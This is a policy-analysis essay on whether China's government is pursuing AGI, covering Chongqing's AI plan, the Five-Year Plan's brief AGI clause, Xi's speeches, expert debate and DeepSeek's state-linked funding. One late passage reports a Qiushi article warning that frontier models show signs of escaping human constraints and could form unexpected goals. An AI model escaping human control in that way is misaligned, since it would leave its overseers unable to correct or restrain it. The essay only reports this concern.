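Chongqing copied the vague national target of 90% uptake but gave no figure for 2025, so even the city's own officials cannot tell from its plan how far they have to go. Most of the plan's other indicators have a starting figure and count things an official could list. The city also promises 50 "future factories", 50 "future schools", 30 "future hospitals" and five "future farms".

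Only the last two indicators in the table are binding (约束性). They commit Chongqing to keeping illegal content out of training data and model output. The other 11, including the targets for scientists and compute, are "expected" (预期性), so the city can miss them without breaking a commitment. A note under the table describes the whole set as guidance.

The plan has no rule tying officials' pay or promotion to these numbers, but it does provide for monitoring key indicators and reviewing progress halfway through and at the end. An earlier rush to build data centres suggests how officials respond to such reviews. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes it in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the Five-Year Plan, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project. Local governments built data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without checking the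 electricity supply or whether anyone needed the computing power. The Five-Year Plan now calls for "orderly" construction, which Schaefer reads as an attempt by the central government to regain control over where data centres go.

Chongqing still wants five times as much compute by 2030, built somewhat ahead of demand. It also wants 59 times as many high-quality datasets, though that number depends heavily on who decides what counts as high quality. On this evidence, the system rewards officials for things they can build, register or open. If a researcher in Chongqing solved continual learning, the discovery would affect the 13 indicators only if the researcher were counted as one of the 50 leading scientists.

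But Chongqing does pay for research on 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. In the plan it approved, the city government asks the city's institute of that name to develop systems that generalise across fields, learn and evolve by themselves, and make decisions driven by values. That is close to Zhu Song-Chun's demanding standard for AGI. In the same paragraph, the city government says it wants to use 通用人工智能 technology in emergency response, healthcare, education and transport. Nobody has yet built a system that meets Zhu's standard, so here the term presumably means general-purpose AI.

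### AGI in the central record before 2026

The central authorities have written much less about AGI than Chongqing has. Chan found only one passing mention of AGI in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which sets goals up to 2030.

The most prominent use of the term 通用人工智能 came in April 2023, when the Politburo met to discuss the economy. In one sentence of the meeting's readout, it told officials to attach importance to (重视) the development of 通用人工智能, foster an environment for innovation, and guard against risks. The sentence included no budget, date, or task for any ministry, so officials could comply by doing almost anything that supported AI, as the Beijing city government did with its measures later that year.

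In April 2025, Xi Jinping convened the Politburo to study AI for the first time since 2018. The fullest public account is a report by the state news agency Xinhua. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Helen Toner of CSET pointed out that the report mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The report also doesn't mention large language models, reasoning models or agents. The omission of AGI is therefore only weak evidence that Xi is indifferent to it, since he could hardly have been indifferent to large language models three months after DeepSeek became world-famous.

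The report was more specific about hardware and risk. Xi called for concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software, so that China controls the systems its AI runs on. He also said that AI brings "unprecedented" risks, without naming a particular technology or danger. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, note in the same forum that Chinese leaders had not used that word about AI risks before.

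Specialists disagree even about what the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning, meant. Toner took it as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest developments, because Zheng works on computer vision and pattern recognition. Qian stresses that Zheng has a theory of AGI. Both descriptions of Zheng can be accurate, but neither shows what Xi wanted to hear.

### One clause in the Five-Year Plan

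The Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which runs to 2030, is the most authoritative of these texts on economic policy. AI is now central to it. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan.

The plan covers AGI in 12 characters, in a section on models and algorithms in chapter 12. The planners first encourage innovation in multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, in which many agents act together. They then add 探索通用人工智能发展路径, literally "explore development paths for general AI".

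English translations of this clause differ. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a full translation by a project on Chinese legal reform, renders it as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The word "actively" has no counterpart in the Chinese. "Towards" also makes general AI a destination, while the Chinese refers only to paths for its development. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan translates the term as "general-purpose AI", and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes "artificial general intelligence". A reader who saw only Triolo's version would think that China had put AGI into its national plan, while one who saw only Costigan's might not see why the clause drew attention.

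The verb is easier to translate, and Chinese planners take some care to choose verbs that match the strength of a commitment. The plan uses the following verbs for AGI and some of its other commitments.

| Commitment | Wording in Chinese | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, basic software and other key technologies | 采取超常规措施 | take extraordinary measures |
| The AI+ initiative | 全面实施 | implement in full |
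| Basic theory and core technologies of AI | 加快突破 | speed up breakthroughs |
| Very large AI computing clusters | 论证建设 | study the case for building |
| AGI | 探索 | explore |
| Spring and autumn breaks for schoolchildren | 探索推行 | explore introducing |

AGI therefore ranks near the bottom, at about the same level as a proposal for school holidays. It is also missing from two lists where a national project might have appeared. In chapter 8, the planners demand "decisive breakthroughs" by extraordinary means in integrated circuits, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Their list of future industries in chapter 5 includes quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces, embodied AI and 6G networks.

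"Explore" is a mild verb, but it is also the natural word for research whose route nobody knows, so it doesn't prove a lack of interest in AGI. A planner who believed in AGI but agreed with Liang that continual learning is still unsolved might have chosen the same verb. The rest of the section also helps such research, since it calls for faster breakthroughs in the basic theory of AI and for better model architectures. But the plan gives AGI no chapter or projects of its own, while the AI+ initiative has a chapter and a box of separate projects, covering power grids, crop breeding, AI teaching assistants and health advice, among other things.

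Costigan points out that the government's work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI. She infers that officials treat it as a longer-term matter. The work report concentrates on AI+ and on keeping China's lead in open-source models.

### Statements since March 2026

In March the planners wanted to study the case for very large computing clusters. By 29 June, a State Council meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang was calling for building them faster, according to National Business Daily. The meeting also promised to support companies in "basic research and frontier exploration" (基础研究和前沿探索). Of the central government's statements in 2026, this comes closest to describing what DeepSeek or Moonshot does. The same meeting called for large-scale commercial use of AI products, so the cabinet evidently saw no conflict between the two aims.

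Xi gave his fullest public speech on AI on 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He had never attended the conference in person before, though it began in 2018 (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*). In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he said China had "actively advanced" the AI+ initiative, and he praised open source. He did not mention AGI. He said AI is moving from the digital world into the physical one, and that every sector should benefit.

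Some of his language went further than the April 2025 report. He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", insisted that AI must always remain under human control, and called on governments to keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this is his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. In January he had used the phrase at a Politburo session about future technologies in general. Arcesati cautions that he may not have meant what AI safety researchers mean by it, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or to independence from foreign suppliers.

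The audience partly explains what Xi left out. He was speaking to foreign governments, many of them from poorer countries, and announcing the start of a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and offered 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system. Even if China had a domestic research programme, he would have had little reason to describe it there.

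Four central statements in the autumn again addressed applications. On 9 October the party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly published opinions on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology. In the passage on AI, which Yicai reproduced, they call for full implementation of AI+ and faster use of AI in connected cars, phones, computers and humanoid robots. They also repeat the demand for breakthroughs in basic theory. Four days later Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told a group of foreign executives and academics that the world needed to "develop, apply and govern" AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

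On 16 October Li Qiang's cabinet heard a report on the progress of AI+ and set priorities for it. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) reports that the meeting called on China "to drive technological innovation through practical applications". The verb in Xinhua's Chinese readout, 牵引, means to pull or tow, so applications are meant to set the direction of research. The ministers based this approach on China's complete range of industries, its many places to try AI out, and its good engineers.

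Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, told National Business Daily that China cannot focus only on pure theory and competing over model size, and should put its limited resources into uses that quickly produce value and data. Pan was giving his own opinion, and the cabinet did not go that far. It still asked for new algorithms and work on key technologies. But the October readout no longer mentions very large clusters or companies' basic research, both of which the June meeting had singled out. Since readouts are summaries, these omissions are only slight evidence of a change of policy, but they do suggest which parts of the June message the cabinet thought worth repeating.

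The industry ministry measures progress much as Chongqing does. Its latest figures, which Yicai reported alongside the October decisions, put China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, with more than 6,600 companies and 2,592 exaflops of computing power for AI. Chongqing's 2030 target of 150 exaflops is about 6% of what the country already has.

In November the National Development and Reform Commission explained how it would extend AI+ over the rest of the plan period. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, it will organise joint efforts to solve practical problems, starting with mining, work at height and disaster relief, which it chose because the work is dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or difficult. It will also keep building national pilot bases for manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine, where companies test AI before wider use. Chongqing is setting up a pilot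 base for recruitment and other personnel services. The commission wants to coordinate the supply of compute, models and data for such industries to make it easier for ordinary companies to start using AI.

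## Does Beijing want AGI? The competing readings

A decade of central policy documents contains a few clauses on AGI and whole chapters on spreading AI through the economy. Specialists who accept this still disagree about what China's leaders want. Some think the leaders want growth and have no AGI project. Others think that AGI is already a central goal and that adoption is the other half of the same plan. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees several races at once, none of them towards AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks Chinese scientists have a different kind of machine in mind, so foreigners may be looking for the wrong signs.

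### Growth through adoption

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue the first view in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and think today's AI methods are promising but will probably fall short of it. Top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they want it. They want to move the economy away from cheap exports and expect AI adoption to help. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of heavy spending on anything like the Manhattan Project.

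An anonymous writer made a similar case in ChinaTalk in April 2025, written as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic points to Liang Wenfeng's meeting with Premier Li Qiang early that year, reportedly about the government's annual work report. The report repeated the previous year's AI+ initiative and mentioned AI phones and computers, so if Liang had asked for an AGI policy, he didn't get one. The writer thought the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* adds that state television's headline on the April 2025 Politburo session called for "an application-oriented approach".

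The weakness of this case is that it mostly shows that Beijing is not in a hurry. A government that expected AGI in twenty years could want it badly and still spend this decade's money on factories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says more cautiously that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also wrote six months before the Five-Year Plan made exploring AGI official policy, though only in a single clause.

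### AGI as half of the plan

Johnson takes the opposite view in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). He describes "two inseparable pillars": breakthroughs in general models, which would give the party control of the technology, and adoption across the economy, which brings in money and political legitimacy.

His local evidence is solid. Two national ministries backed Zhu Song-Chun's AGI institute when it opened in Beijing in 2020. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a competition that drew more than 300 teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute set up an AGI centre in 2024. In April 2025, Shanghai launched a programme covering five branches of AGI, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

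Johnson's national evidence depends on a generous reading of the texts. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan for 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", and he concludes that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. But nine months later the Five-Year Plan listed such models and AGI separately. He also says the AI+ initiative contains "AGI-linked targets", but its only numerical targets are for the uptake of smart devices and agents. He finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech by Xi, though he acknowledges that Xi never used the term. If leaders can pursue AGI without naming it, and adoption targets count as AGI targets, it is hard to think of a policy text that would prove him wrong.

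A more modest version of his argument holds up. Officials ask for basic research and adoption in the same documents, and they evidently expect each to help the other. Foreign analysts who treat robotaxis as proof that Beijing has no interest in frontier research are mistaken. But a government can support frontier research because it wants better models for industry.

A commentary in The Wire China revived the argument in September 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had surprised people who thought Chinese labs were not focused on the frontier. The commentary blames analysts who took Beijing's interest in deployment as a sign that China is "not AGI-pilled", slang for not believing that AGI is coming soon and will change everything. The two models are good evidence that the labs are trying to reach the frontier, but much weaker evidence of what the government wants. ChinaTalk's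 Skeptic had already conceded that some start-ups were ambitious.

### Several races at once

Brookings says Chinese companies are running three races: to make models more efficient, to get people to adopt them, and to build AI into physical products such as cars, phones, smart glasses and robots. To make models more efficient, labs design them to use only some of their parts for each piece of text, or store their numbers less precisely to save memory. To encourage adoption, they give models away, and downloads of Chinese models on the sharing site Hugging Face have overtaken those of American ones. The robot maker Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

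Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI across many industries and services. He did see a programme resembling the Manhattan Project, but one meant to make China largely self-sufficient in chips.

This account describes what Chinese companies do better than the other three. It is a less reliable guide to what they want, because they have so few chips. A lab that cared only about AGI but had a small fraction of OpenAI's compute would also work hard on efficiency. Liang, for one, would buy far more chips if he could. Brookings acknowledges that US export controls and a shortage of money explain part of the pattern. But the chip shortage does not explain the policy documents, because officials can write AGI into a plan without any chips. Chan's claim about policymakers is therefore better supported than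 any conclusion about the labs.

### A different machine

Qian argues that Americans and Chinese often mean different things by AGI. Many researchers at the leading US labs expect AI to work entirely in software, writing code and doing AI research until it can build its own successor. Qian finds that Chinese scientists and founders more often describe a loop that runs through the physical world. A model takes in language, images and sound and predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action. A robot then carries out the action, and the model trains on the result. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has described almost exactly this loop. Zhang Bo, a pioneer of robotics research at Tsinghua University, describes a sequence that begins with chatbots, continues with software agents and ends with interaction with the physical world.

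Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) agree in *China's Embodied AI* that China is pursuing robots and drones both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. If AGI needs robots and factories as much as chips, China's manufacturing becomes an advantage and its compute shortage matters less.

Qian describes the leadership as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and says the idea of AGI came from scientists and is slowly gaining influence at the top. One piece of evidence is that the Five-Year Plan encourages swarm intelligence, which the Tsinghua scientist Zhang Yaqin had discussed in a 2025 speech on AGI. But the State Council's 2017 AI plan already listed swarm intelligence as a research field, so the planners need not have taken it from Zhang.

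China also has no agreed path to AGI, as Qian acknowledges. DeepSeek, for example, puts robots last. Qian suspects that officials who fund robots are thinking about China's low birth rate and shrinking workforce. Both Qian and Chan would therefore expect a city to pay for a robot training ground.

### Wording, money, institutes, chips and labs

The Five-Year Plan includes AGI, but as a low priority, so its wording rules out only the extreme positions. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026), one participant argued that even a low priority matters, because priorities in a five-year plan usually influence the criteria for promoting provincial leaders. They also expected more concrete documents within months. Chongqing's AI plan in July was one, though its indicators do not track progress towards AGI.

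Public money has gone mostly to chips and to AI in general. The national AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan had about $300 million, according to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, and paid for dozens of small projects. The industry ministry later named AGI as a funding area, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse, but the projects it described required data centres with 1,024 AI chips, while US companies were building clusters of about 100,000. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised a trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but for everything from chips to biomanufacturing. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in extra subsidies for semiconductors in *China's next five-year bet on AI*.

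These figures count against Johnson, though not decisively. Chips are useful for AGI, phones and missiles, so a chip subsidy does not show which of them officials care about most. And some AGI research needs few chips, according to Liang.

The state funds institutes that pursue AGI. Hannas and colleagues report that those in Wuhan include the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute and a consortium led by Peking University. CSET's study of papers from 2018 to 2022 found that most covered routine applications but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI. It concluded that "China's claims" to be working towards AGI are genuine. That is a fair conclusion about the scientists, but governments everywhere pay for research that their leaders have never heard of, and the papers do not show that anyone in Beijing directs the work towards AGI.

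Johnson believes that someone in Beijing wants AGI. He writes that the state is mobilising institutes, elite labs and companies under a "new national system" (新型举国体制). One of his examples is the investment firm Shanda, which recruited a Tsinghua professor to start an AGI company. He sees this as private capital moving to match the party's priorities, but Shanda may just have hoped to make money.

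Chip policy is the best evidence of how urgent Beijing considers AGI, because officials had to choose between AI companies' demand for chips and the interests of Chinese chipmakers. After Washington relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect the chipmakers. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, concludes in *Kimi and Xi* (2026) that leaders who expect AGI to take longer can make Alibaba and ByteDance wait for domestic chips. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would want every H200 it could get.

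The limits on foreign chips are compatible with wanting AGI eventually. Washington could ban the chips again, so leaders planning for 2035 might sensibly accept slower progress at the labs now. Arcesati also describes the policy as a mixed strategy that allows some foreign chips for the more advanced tasks while Huawei catches up.

The government has treated the labs more like promising exporters than like weapons laboratories. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download, including its American competitors. Chen and Gu (2026) later counted K3 as a member of the "China team" in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk saw no government system for catching an unusually dangerous model before release, though a colleague thought the internet regulator was probably in close informal contact with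 the labs. If Johnson is right that the party wants AGI as a sovereign capability, its leaders do not yet seem to think that current models are close enough to AGI to keep them in China.

On this evidence, AGI has become a higher priority for Beijing, but only slightly so far. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are closest to the truth about the central government, as long as they mean that AGI is a low priority and not that leaders reject it. Qian gives a better account of the scientists the state funds. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, also reaches a mixed verdict, finding that AGI is moving up Beijing's priority list but does not guide Chinese AI as it does Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

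### From Eddie Wu's speech to Xi's intentions

Johnson's article infers the Party-state's view from what Chinese companies say and do, as writing about China often does. He quotes a September 2025 speech on AGI and superintelligence by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, then says that the speech and the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model show that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary".

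For that to follow, Wu would have to mean what he said and also be expressing the leadership's view. The first condition is arguable. In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, Afra argues that Wu is a believer. ChinaTalk's editor, who introduced the piece, also found Wu sincere but thought the rise in Alibaba's share price probably explained more.

The second condition is the main problem, even if Wu is sincere, because other executives have said the opposite. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argues that China should use AI to solve practical development problems and contrasts this with the American pursuit of AGI. Huawei is at least as close to the state as Alibaba, so if Wu's speech shows that the party believes in AGI, Ren's remarks should equally show that it doesn't.

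Wu's speech is more likely to reflect his own views or his shareholders' hopes than the party's wishes. Executives who want to please the government tend to repeat its vocabulary, and Wu went beyond the language of the AI+ opinions, published a month earlier. The usual argument for reading the speech as a sign of what the party wants is that Chinese executives cannot safely contradict the party in public. There is some truth in this, particularly since the crackdown on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that officials tolerate talk of superintelligence.

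A company's statement would be good evidence of state intent if it revealed something the state had done, such as a ministry signing a contract with an AGI milestone or a state shareholder instructing the company on what to research. Wu's speech revealed no such action.

### What official silence can show

Xi's failure to mention AGI in a speech is evidence only to the extent that he would probably have mentioned it if he were pursuing it. Official silence is therefore strong evidence against a national campaign but very weak evidence against a secret laboratory. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an observer thinks Beijing is equally likely to have an AGI programme or not, and that without one officials would certainly say nothing. If the programme needed help from thousands of local officials, it might have only a 10% chance of staying out of public documents, and silence would cut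 the probability that it exists from 50% to about 9%. If it were a small military project with a 90% chance of staying secret, silence would cut that probability only to about 47%.

Some of China's AI work is secret. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence. In an October 2025 guideline, the internet regulator told officials not to put state secrets into AI models that are not cleared for them. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk took this as a hint that special, cleared systems exist. Such a system could be an ordinary chatbot on a closed network, though, and nothing like AGI.

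China's chip programme is a useful comparison because it is about as sensitive as an AGI programme would be. Outsiders learned from Reuters that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the advanced lithography machines China cannot buy. But China had announced in 2014 that it meant to lead in all major parts of the chip industry by 2030, and the current Five-Year Plan is just as open about that goal. If officials handled AGI in the same way, outsiders might not know about the laboratory, but they should still see the goal stated publicly.

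Leaders could also have diplomatic reasons to hide the ambition. ChinaTalk's Believer suggests that Chinese officials play down competition to avoid frightening Washington. This might explain Xi's silence at an international conference in Shanghai, but it is a poor explanation for ministries' instructions to provincial officials, who can't pursue a goal they haven't been told about.

Another possibility is that Beijing names a goal only once it looks reachable. The Politburo first mentioned AGI a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and the Five-Year Plan did so the year after DeepSeek became famous. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's Shanghai speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group describes a similar pattern in how officials treated the safety of the underlying models. They considered it a distant concern while Chinese models lagged and gave it more attention as the models approached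 the frontier. But planners also name distant goals, since the same Five-Year Plan lists nuclear fusion as a future industry although nobody has a commercial fusion reactor. This habit may explain why AGI appeared late, but not why it ranks below fusion.

Official vocabulary can also hide frontier research unintentionally. Qian gives the example of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab. In September 2025 it published work on a system that feeds records of its AI agents' actions back into training, and said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. An American lab might have called this a step towards self-improving AI. The institute tied it to the AI+ adoption targets, so someone who searched Chinese documents for "AGI" or "recursive self-improvement" would have missed it. Silence about AGI is therefore weak evidence of what state-funded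 researchers are doing, though better evidence of what leaders have asked for.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's authoritative theory journal, became much more explicit about the dangers of advanced AI. Its article on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. Only two months earlier, VandeHei (2026) had written in *Inside China's mind on AI* that China does not get worked up about "humanity-ending rogue AI".

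jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs adds that it may be only the journal's own view, that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely as an "intelligence burst", and that the article does not call for slowing down. Much of the rest concerns deepfakes, cyberattacks, poor countries' lack of compute and US export controls.

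The article is strong evidence that at least some people in the party's upper ranks have thought about AI far more advanced than today's, but it does not show that they want to build it. A leader who took the warning seriously might try to build it first, or might hold the labs back. In July, Xinhua wrote in its commentary on Xi's speech that AI should become a "trusted tool" for humanity, a phrase that is equally consistent with a cautious government and an ambitious one.

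### What would separate the readings

More speeches are unlikely to settle the dispute, since each side can fit them to its own reading. Decisions that require the state to give something up would be better evidence.

| What an observer might see | Whose account it would support |
|---|---|
| Beijing lets labs import all the foreign chips they can get, even though Huawei loses sales | Johnson's: officials are giving up self-reliance for speed |
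| The state gathers chips from scattered data centres and assigns them to one or two labs for research | Johnson's: AGI has become a directed project |
| By 2028, halfway through the Five-Year Plan, the AGI clause has produced no budget, project or capability target | Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's: AGI was never a priority |
| Labs get plenty of chips and still put cheap, efficient open models first | Chan's: the companies chose these races |
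| The state pays for robots that have no planned job, in order to train general models | Qian's: embodied research serves AGI as well as industry |

The second row resembles a test ChinaTalk proposed in 2025, when it said a radical centralisation of resources and a new tone in public statements could signal a change. Such a change would be hard to hide. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cited estimates that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but said they were spread across many small and often underused ones. The cabinet's call in June 2026 for faster construction of very large clusters is a small step towards centralisation. It would be stronger evidence if the clusters went to researchers rather than paying customers.

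A state takeover of a leading lab would be more dramatic but harder to interpret. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (2026) describes scenarios involving a hypothetical Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. In one scenario, the government keeps the full model for itself, lets the company release only a weakened version, and partly nationalises the lab. Three members of the ChinaTalk team put the chance of this at 15%. Officials might do it because they wanted AGI, wanted a cyberweapon, or were scared of the model. The lab's next assignment would reveal more about their motive, especially if the government told it to build a more capable successor.

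## What the state can give the labs or withhold

The Chinese government can influence an AI company without taking it over. State funds can buy its shares, officials can affect which chips it gets, and regulators decide whether it may offer a chatbot to the public or list on a stock exchange. DeepSeek has had to deal with the state on all four in the past two years. Its shareholder records and the leaked investor meeting also make it easier to study than its rivals.

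### The terms of DeepSeek's first round

DeepSeek raised a little over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026 on terms that few founders could get. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), citing the US technology publication The Information, reports that outside investors put their money into a limited partnership rather than into DeepSeek itself. Liang Wenfeng manages the partnership and makes its decisions, while the investors supply money and share the profits. They have no votes in DeepSeek and must keep their stakes for five years, though a Chinese summary of the same reporting says the lock-up ends early if the company lists.

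Even the largest companies accepted these terms. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists 10 billion yuan from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, and 3 billion each from JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital. The investors also knew that Liang would put research ahead of profit, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

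Unlike the other outside investors, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly, received votes and can sell without waiting five years. The state set up this fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, much of it from the older state semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund. Liang himself was the biggest investor in DeepSeek's round, although Jiang notes earlier speculation that the Big Fund would lead it. The AI fund paid about 1 billion yuan, less than 2% of its capital.

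An investor's share is the amount it paid divided by the company's value after the round. Reuters put DeepSeek's value at more than $50 billion (roughly 340 billion yuan), Jiang's source put it at about 400 billion yuan, and *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) put it near 330 billion yuan. If the value was 350 billion yuan, an investor that paid 1 billion yuan got 0.29% of the company.

The company register helps to choose between these figures. *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that in July the register listed the fund's stake as about 0.28%. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) gives the fund's payment more exactly, as 980 million yuan. Together these imply a valuation of about 350 billion yuan. At 400 billion, the same payment would have bought only about 0.25%.

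### What a 0.28% vote is worth

The fund's stake gives it almost no voting power. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's articles, merge it or increase its capital, so an opponent needs more than a third to block such a decision. Even forcing an extra shareholders' meeting takes 10%. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* reports that Liang had gathered all the voting rights himself before the round. If he kept everything he did not sell to the fund, he could outvote it by more than 300 to one.

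Direct ownership gives the fund access to information. Shareholders in a Chinese limited liability company may read its board resolutions and financial reports, and may ask to see the account books. This access is useful at DeepSeek, which told investors in its next funding round very little. The fund can learn how much the company spends on chips without asking Liang for a favour.

A small stake can also come with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Investors call such a holding a "golden share" because its rights matter far more than its size. Nobody has reported that the AI fund has a board seat or veto at DeepSeek, so on the known terms it can monitor Liang but not direct him. A shareholder agreement could grant either without the public register showing it.

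### The second round and the growth of state money

DeepSeek suspended its second round in July after the leak but later went ahead with it. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* dates the round to October. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* notes that DeepSeek has not announced the amount or the terms, but it is widely reported to have raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 615.5 billion. Those figures imply that the new shares make up 17.1% of the company. The change DeepSeek registered on 17 November, detailed in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026), implies 17.4%, so the reported figures are probably about right.

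| | June round | October round |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | about 350 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| Paid by the national AI fund | about 1 billion yuan | about 1 billion yuan |
| The fund's registered share afterwards | 0.28% | 0.39% |
| Share of the money from state investors | 2% | 27% |

The last row shows the biggest change. State investors put in about 1 billion yuan in June and about 28 billion in October. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities each contributed between 2 billion and 8 billion. The AI fund took about 0.9% of the new shares, three times what it needed to maintain its percentage stake.

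The state put more money into DeepSeek without gaining more votes. The new investors, including the state-owned ones, entered another partnership without voting rights, which is managed by a company that Liang owns 99% of. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's direct and indirect ownership at about 67% even after the round. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, writes that investors who asked for better conditions were told there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also turned down at least one backer whom several investment firms wanted to bring in. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from such a structure.

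The investors may still draw DeepSeek towards applications. 杨 reports that most of the industrial investors care mainly about using DeepSeek's technology in their own businesses, and that some internet platforms plan to work with the company. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services, so they have a use for models that run cheaply and reliably. But none of the investors can vote for a new product line. They can offer DeepSeek contracts, which Liang can decline.

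For now the money gives Liang more freedom to do so. According to 钛媒体, DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, lost more than 700 million, and spent 11 billion on AI infrastructure. The two funding rounds together would cover infrastructure spending at that pace for about eight years, though Liang would much rather spend faster, and he may. Still, the state would find it hard to steer him by offering more money, because he already has so much and holds nearly all the votes.

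Other labs have been more exposed to government investors. In March 2025 Zhipu raised money from state companies in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within three weeks. Local governments usually invest to attract jobs, offices and customers for local industry. These goals fit the AI+ initiative better than they fit a ten-year research programme. That month the central government also announced a 20-year venture fund that aims to attract about a trillion yuan for technology companies. That longer horizon suits AGI research better, but the government did not reserve the money for AI, let alone AGI.

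### What the money buys in chips

DeepSeek is likely to spend a large part of its money on chips, which cost much more in China than elsewhere. 钛媒体 reports that DeepSeek doubled its target for the second round partly because chip prices were rising and partly because it wanted to hold cash in case the AI boom ends. During the talks, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times what such a server costs in most countries.

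If DeepSeek spent all 105.5 billion yuan on these servers, it would get about 56,000 chips at the lower price or 44,000 at the higher one. Outside China, the same money would buy more than 220,000. Buying the servers in China would roughly double DeepSeek's computing power, but the company would still have about a twentieth of what OpenAI is expected to control at the end of 2026. It would also use up the largest venture round any Chinese AI company has raised.

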